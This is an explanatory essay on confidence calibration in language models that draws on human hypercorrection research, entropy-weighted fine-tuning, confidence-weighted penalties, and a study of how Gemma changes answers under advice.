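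In a separate test, Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model the original trace and asked it to reassess the confidence without changing the answer. Telling the model to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident. The improvement may be partly hedging, and neither ECE nor the similar statistic the researchers measured can rule that out.

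The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that consider alternatives with models that rarely do, while Mei and colleagues gave more time to models that already reasoned at length. When Yoon and colleagues forced a reasoning model to continue by adding "Wait", its calibration did not reliably improve either. Extra reasoning can reveal a reason for doubt when a model considers an alternative, but it may only make the model more confident in an argument it repeats.

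### What lower confidence would do to answers

Together, these findings suggest that making an overconfident model less sure should lead it to check more, as long as training changes its internal confidence and not just the number it states. The longer low-confidence responses after CSFT are consistent with this, but checking more doesn't necessarily mean the model will correct more of its errors.

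Steering lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so it resembles hedging more than good calibration. A model with a high AUROC would be less confident mainly when it was wrong, and its extra checks would go where they could help. The repair rates from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this would matter. Suppose 60% of a model's proposals are right:

- Lowering confidence on every answer would repair an extra 0.8% of all answers and spoil an extra 1.4%, a net loss of 0.6 percentage points.
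- Lowering confidence only on wrong answers would give a gain of 0.8 points.
- Also raising confidence on right answers would add another 1.2 points by preventing needless changes, for a total gain of 2 points.

The counts are small, so these figures are only a rough guide to the likely size of the effect. Even if every wrong answer were identified, more than half of the gain would come from leaving right answers unchanged. To repair many more errors, a model would need checks that are better at finding them, which lower confidence alone doesn't provide.

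## How people and models correct confident errors

Psychologists have found that people correct errors they were confident about more readily than errors they were unsure about, as long as someone gives them the right answer, and call this effect hypercorrection.

A calibration reward also penalizes confident errors most. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. This similarity to hypercorrection doesn't show that a model trained with such a reward will learn to fix its confident errors first, because hypercorrection happens after outside feedback, while self-verification happens before a person or model has been told that anything is wrong.

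### The hypercorrection experiment

Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe, psychologists at Columbia University, first reported the effect in 2001. Their participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as which poison killed Socrates, and rated their confidence in each answer. After a wrong answer, they saw the right one. About five minutes later, participants took a surprise retest on some of the same questions. They wrote down three possible answers to each and marked the one they believed.

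Participants corrected confident errors more often than less confident ones. Most theories of memory had predicted the opposite, because people are usually most confident in their strongest memories, and strong memories interfere with new ones. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) reports figures from 2001 alongside two new experiments. The table shows the share of errors that participants corrected at retest.

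| Confidence in the error | 2001 | 2006, Experiment 1 | 2006, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| Medium | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| High | 87% | 82% | 77% |

The effect appeared each time, but it was much smaller in the later experiments. The 2001 figures come from only 23 people, those who made errors at all three levels of confidence.

Researchers usually summarize hypercorrection with a statistic called gamma. They take pairs of errors by the same person, where the person corrected only one and had been more confident in one than the other. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the person corrected the error they had been more confident in, minus the share in which they corrected the other. *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence* (Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber, 2013) gives the average gamma in the 2001 article as 0.36, which means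 that in about 68% of pairs, the person corrected the error they had been more confident in. In the 2006 experiments, gamma was 0.13 and 0.16, or about 57% and 58% of pairs. Confidence therefore predicts which errors a person will correct, but only weakly.

In the 2001 data, participants often still remembered their original wrong answer after correcting it, but by then they usually knew it was wrong. They listed it among their three retest answers 51% of the time after low-confidence errors, 86% after medium-confidence errors and 77% after high-confidence errors.

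### Surprise or prior knowledge

One explanation is surprise. A person who was sure of an answer doesn't expect to see a different one, so the correction attracts more attention and is easier to remember. To test this, Butterfield and Metcalfe had participants press a key whenever they heard a faint tone. Some of the tones sounded while the right answer was on the screen. Participants should miss more of these tones if the answer held their attention.

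Participants did miss more tones after confident errors than after doubtful ones. They also missed more after right answers given with low confidence, so the mismatch between expectation and outcome seemed to draw their attention, rather than the mistake itself. They were more likely to correct an error at retest if they had missed the tone after it. In the first experiment, tones sounded more often after confident errors, which might have affected the results. In the second, a tone sounded during 75% of corrections regardless of the response, and the results were nearly the same.

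Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, similarly found that people remembered the source of feedback better after confident errors and after right answers they had doubted. A brain-imaging study, *Neural Correlates of People's Hypercorrection of Their False Beliefs* (2012), also supports the surprise account.

The other explanation is prior knowledge. Someone who knows a lot about European geography might confidently name Glasgow as the capital of Scotland, but has probably heard that the capital is Edinburgh, so the correction only has to strengthen something already in memory. A person who knows nothing about Scotland would guess with less confidence and have to learn the answer from scratch.

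Metcalfe and Finn tested this in *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors* (2011). After confident errors, people more often claimed they had known the right answer all along. That could be hindsight, so in further experiments the researchers told participants they were wrong without giving them the answer. After a confident error, participants were more likely to pick the right answer from a list and to produce it when they tried again, and they needed fewer of its letters as a hint.

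Sitzman and colleagues compared the two explanations directly. They showed 32 students the right answers and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether they had known each one all along. The average gamma correlation with later correction was 0.71 for this rating and 0.27 for confidence. When both ratings were in one statistical model, confidence added little or nothing. The comparison is somewhat biased towards prior knowledge, because students gave that rating after seeing the answer and could take into account how easy it seemed to remember.

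Evidence from question difficulty avoids that problem. When students received immediate feedback, they corrected 80% of their errors on easy questions, 57% on medium ones and 26% on hard ones. Their average confidence in those errors was 16%, 16% and 13%, so correction rates can evidently differ widely even when confidence hardly differs.

In another experiment, Sitzman and colleagues delayed the feedback by 25 minutes so that students would be less likely to remember how confident they had been. The share of confidence ratings they could recall to within 10 points fell from 97% to 80%, but hypercorrection was about the same (gamma of 0.19, compared with 0.21 with immediate feedback). This is only modest evidence against surprise as the explanation, because students still remembered most of their ratings, and rereading a question could make them feel sure of the same wrong answer again.

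Prior knowledge probably explains most of hypercorrection, though perhaps not all of it. Butterfield and Metcalfe found that a small correlation between confidence and correction (0.11) remained after they adjusted for how hard each question was for people in general, but that adjustment can't account for what each participant knew. In *Hypercorrection of high confidence errors in the classroom*, a study of an introductory horticulture course, students who already knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their errors and better at correcting them.

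### Corrections that do and don't last

Hypercorrection can hide how much of the original error survives. Butler, Fazio and Marsh studied this in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011). According to Duke Today's *New Insights Into How to Correct False Knowledge*, 50 students answered 120 science questions, such as what a camel stores in its hump, and saw the right answer after each. The half who were retested six minutes later corrected 86% of their errors, while the half who were retested a week later corrected 56%.

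After a week, people were still more likely to correct errors they had made confidently than errors they had been less sure of. But when they forgot a correction, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer if they had originally been confident in it.

Fazio's dissertation reports that confident errors people corrected after feedback stayed corrected a week later. Butler recommends practice at retrieving the right answer, since a single correction is often not enough. The two are compatible, because people who have already produced the right answer once have had some of that practice.

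The effect is also smaller in older adults. In *On Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, they corrected high-confidence errors as well as young adults did and low-confidence errors better, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of error. Their brain activity suggested that they paid close attention to every correction, surprising or not. So a weaker link between confidence and correction can mean better learning overall.

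### Feedback that is false

The original experiments always gave people the correct answer. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich sometimes gave them a plausible wrong one instead. In one experiment, participants who answered incorrectly saw the correct answer, and those who answered correctly saw a wrong one. They had to remember the word they saw, whether or not it was correct.

After errors, people again remembered the feedback better when they had been more confident in their answer (gamma of 0.29). After right answers, the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance (0.11). The difference between these two correlations was not statistically significant in that experiment, but people did not show the effect in any of the five experiments when false feedback followed a right answer. When participants later had to give the true answer, they tended to return to their original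 right answers, especially if they had been confident in them.

Metcalfe and Eich conclude that people know more about whether they are right than their stated confidence shows, probably because they can evaluate the feedback when they see it. But in a later experiment in *Memory and truth*, some participants received false feedback after an error and learned it in the same way as true feedback, with a gamma of 0.40. People who didn't know the answer had little basis for rejecting another wrong one.

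### Before anyone supplies the answer

People and models that check their own work get no feedback, true or false, to learn from. Sitzman and colleagues had 16 people take both tests without seeing any answers in between. They scored 46% on the second test, about what other groups had scored on the first. Groups that received feedback scored about 80% on the second test. Nobody asked the 16 to check their answers, and a forgotten fact is hard to work out by thinking about it. Still, almost all the improvement in these experiments depended on feedback.

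Before feedback, by contrast, people do more work on answers they are less confident in. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) had people solve reasoning problems by giving the first answer that came to mind and rating how right it felt. Participants could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

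Low confidence seems to cause some of this extra work. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) gave people two versions of a visual task that were equally hard to get right but produced different levels of confidence. People asked for more information in the version where they felt less sure, much as a model backtracks when its confidence is steered down.

High confidence can also make people neglect evidence. Rollwage and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity while people judged the direction of moving dots and then saw more dots. After a confident decision, people took in further evidence that supported it but largely failed to process evidence against it. In a hypercorrection experiment, by contrast, people see the right answer stated plainly and don't have to weigh it against anything. People therefore correct confident errors easily once somebody points them out, but are least likely to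 find these errors themselves.

Asking people to rate their confidence may itself change how they work, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Double and Birney found that on abstract reasoning puzzles, rating their confidence tended to help people who already believed in their ability and to hurt those who didn't. This may be because the question draws attention to beliefs about oneself rather than to the problem. Experiments on calibration training need a control for this effect, since a prompt that asks for confidence could affect a model's reasoning even without a calibration reward.

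### What a model learns from an error

A calibration reward gives a model much less information than a hypercorrection experiment gives a person. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on the model's stated confidence but not on what the right answer is, so training can favour the right answer only if the model gives that answer in another response.

In the closest human parallel, Metcalfe and Finn told people to try again. People did better on the second try after confident errors than after less confident ones, because they often half knew the answer. A model that is confidently wrong may have no such partial knowledge. In the rethinking experiment of Jang and colleagues, a second attempt helped most where the model's stated confidence was lowest. This is the reverse of the human pattern, but the comparison is loose because the experiment covered only low-confidence answers, and the researchers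 told the model that its confidence was low, not that its answer was wrong.

Fine-tuning on the right answer is a better analogue of hypercorrection. For each token, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning raises the right token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. So when the model is confident in a wrong token, fine-tuning raises the right token's logit sharply and lowers the wrong token's by about as much.

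A stronger push doesn't mean a quicker correction, however. For illustration, suppose that a question has two possible answers, each a single token, and that training can adjust their logits directly. With a step size of 0.5, one update has these effects:

| Probability of the right answer before | Change in the gap between the logits | Probability of the right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (confident error) | 0.95 | 12% |
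| 40% (doubtful error) | 0.60 | 55% |

The confident error gets the larger update, but the right answer starts at such a low probability that the model would still answer wrongly afterward. Raising the right answer above 50% takes four such updates for the confident error and only one for the doubtful error. In this simple case, fine-tuning corrects low-confidence errors first, the opposite of hypercorrection.

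The example leaves out prior knowledge, which seems to matter most in people. A person's confidence in a wrong answer can rise along with their knowledge of the right one. But a model's probabilities for competing answers must add up to 1, so if it gives 95% to a wrong answer, it can give at most 5% to the right one. The model might still have learned related facts that make the correction easier. And because the same weights affect many answers, a real update could correct the error faster or slower than the calculation suggests.

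### The cost of overriding a confident model

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes when fine-tuning contradicts a confident model. The researchers looked for tokens in the training data to which the model gave a low probability while being nearly certain of something else, and called these "confident conflicts". They are common in examples written by people or other models, but rare in text that the model writes itself, which is what reinforcement learning trains on.

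Fitting these tokens seems to damage unrelated abilities. When Diao and colleagues left out tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty, the usual loss of general ability almost disappeared. They argue that the large updates needed to overcome a confident prediction overwrite representations the model also uses for other tasks.

Leaving tokens out also discards training data, so their final method instead weights each token by the model's uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of one token and rises as the model spreads its probability over more of them. The weight is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens divided by its maximum, ln 20. In the two-answer example, the confident error would get a weight of about 0.07 and the doubtful error about 0.22, so the confident error would get the smaller push.

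Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on maths solutions, and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows the changes in average score, in percentage points.

| Model | Maths, ordinary fine-tuning | Maths, entropy-weighted | General tests, ordinary fine-tuning | General tests, entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.1 | +1.0 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
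| Qwen2.5-32B | +22.7 | +21.7 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | +5.6 | +4.9 | −6.0 | −3.9 |

The models kept nearly all of the improvement in maths and lost less elsewhere. In effect, the method makes a model learn least from the kind of correction that people remember best. But a model can confidently disagree with its training data without being wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model predicts the word "ball" where the training data has "truncated icosahedron". "Ball" isn't wrong, so ignoring the correction does little harm. Ignoring corrections to false beliefs could do much more.

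### Heavier penalties for confident errors

Developers can also make reinforcement learning treat confident errors more severely without asking the model for a confidence number. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, define confidence as how much more probable a response has become since training began. If c is the logarithm of that increase, their method multiplies the penalty for a wrong response by

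1 + α ln(1 + eᶜ)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 1, a wrong response that has become about seven times as probable (c = 2) has its penalty multiplied by 3.13. The factor is 1.69 for one whose probability hasn't changed, and 1.05 for one that has become much less probable (c = −3). Right responses keep their usual reward.

The aim is to stop training from reinforcing a wrong line of reasoning at the expense of alternatives. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, and report that it rose for every number of attempts on two maths benchmarks, with three different models. If a model can still produce right answers, later training has more of them to reinforce. These scores are based on separate attempts, though, so they don't show whether the model catches an error within one.

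It is also unclear how much the improvement depends on confidence. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the number of tokens in the response. In a 500-token response, a total of 2 becomes 0.004 and a total of −3 becomes −0.006, so the two factors become 1.695 and 1.690. The method would then penalize almost all wrong responses equally, and more heavily than usual. Comparing the method with a uniform increase in the penalty of the same size would show whether singling out confident errors makes a difference.

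Nobody appears to have published a direct test of hypercorrection in a language model. In a simple test, researchers could ask a model factual questions, record its stated confidence in each answer, fine-tune it briefly on the right answers to those it missed, and ask the questions again. They could then compare how often the model corrected confident errors and doubtful ones. To separate the effect of confidence from that of prior knowledge, they would need to record the probability the model assigned to each right answer before fine-tuning. Training the model further on unrelated material and then retesting it would show whether confident errors return in models as they do in people.

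### When models change their minds

Experiments on advice come closest to the human studies, because the model receives outside information and can then keep or change its answer. Its weights stay the same. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then was given another model's supposed answer and accuracy before making a final choice. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could control whether it agreed or disagreed.

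The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, not from a number that it wrote, and adjusted it to match accuracy. A model sees only what is in its prompt, so they could also hide its first answer before it chose again, which wouldn't work with people because they would remember their answer.

When Gemma could not see its first answer and received no advice, it changed its answer on roughly 12% of questions, mostly when its initial confidence had been low. People similarly reconsider answers that feel less right, but Gemma's changes may just be ordinary variation between two responses to the same question.

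When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it. Its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high, whereas it was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden. Self-verification nearly always happens with the answer visible, so this bias could make a model approve its own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also tended to keep visible answers.

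In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own. So the model wasn't simply copying the answer in its prompt, and a model can reject such an answer when the error is easy to see. It was less certain on the latitude questions, where it seemed to treat seeing its own choice as evidence for that choice.

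Disagreement had the opposite effect. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's answer 85% of the time. An ideal reasoner would switch only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence in its first answer. The table compares the threshold set by this rule with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
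|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually deferred to an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, no better than a coin flip, unless its own confidence was above 77%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount. Showing the model its first answer lowered its rate of switching answers to 39%, but mostly because a bias toward keeping that answer offset its overreaction to opposing advice.

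People in Metcalfe and Eich's experiments were better than Gemma at keeping their right answers, although their task was different. They could often tell when feedback was false. Gemma could judge the advice only by the adviser's stated accuracy, and it gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer.

Gemma also switched abruptly, mostly keeping its answer just above the threshold and mostly changing it just below. If calibration training lowered this internal confidence from 98% to 90% on every answer, advice from a 60%-accurate source would go from usually failing to change the model's answer to usually changing it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Kumaran and colleagues didn't study calibration training, which might lower the confidence a model writes down without changing its internal probabilities. But if it lowers those too, it could make a model more likely to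 abandon a right answer when advised to, without making it any better at finding a wrong one.
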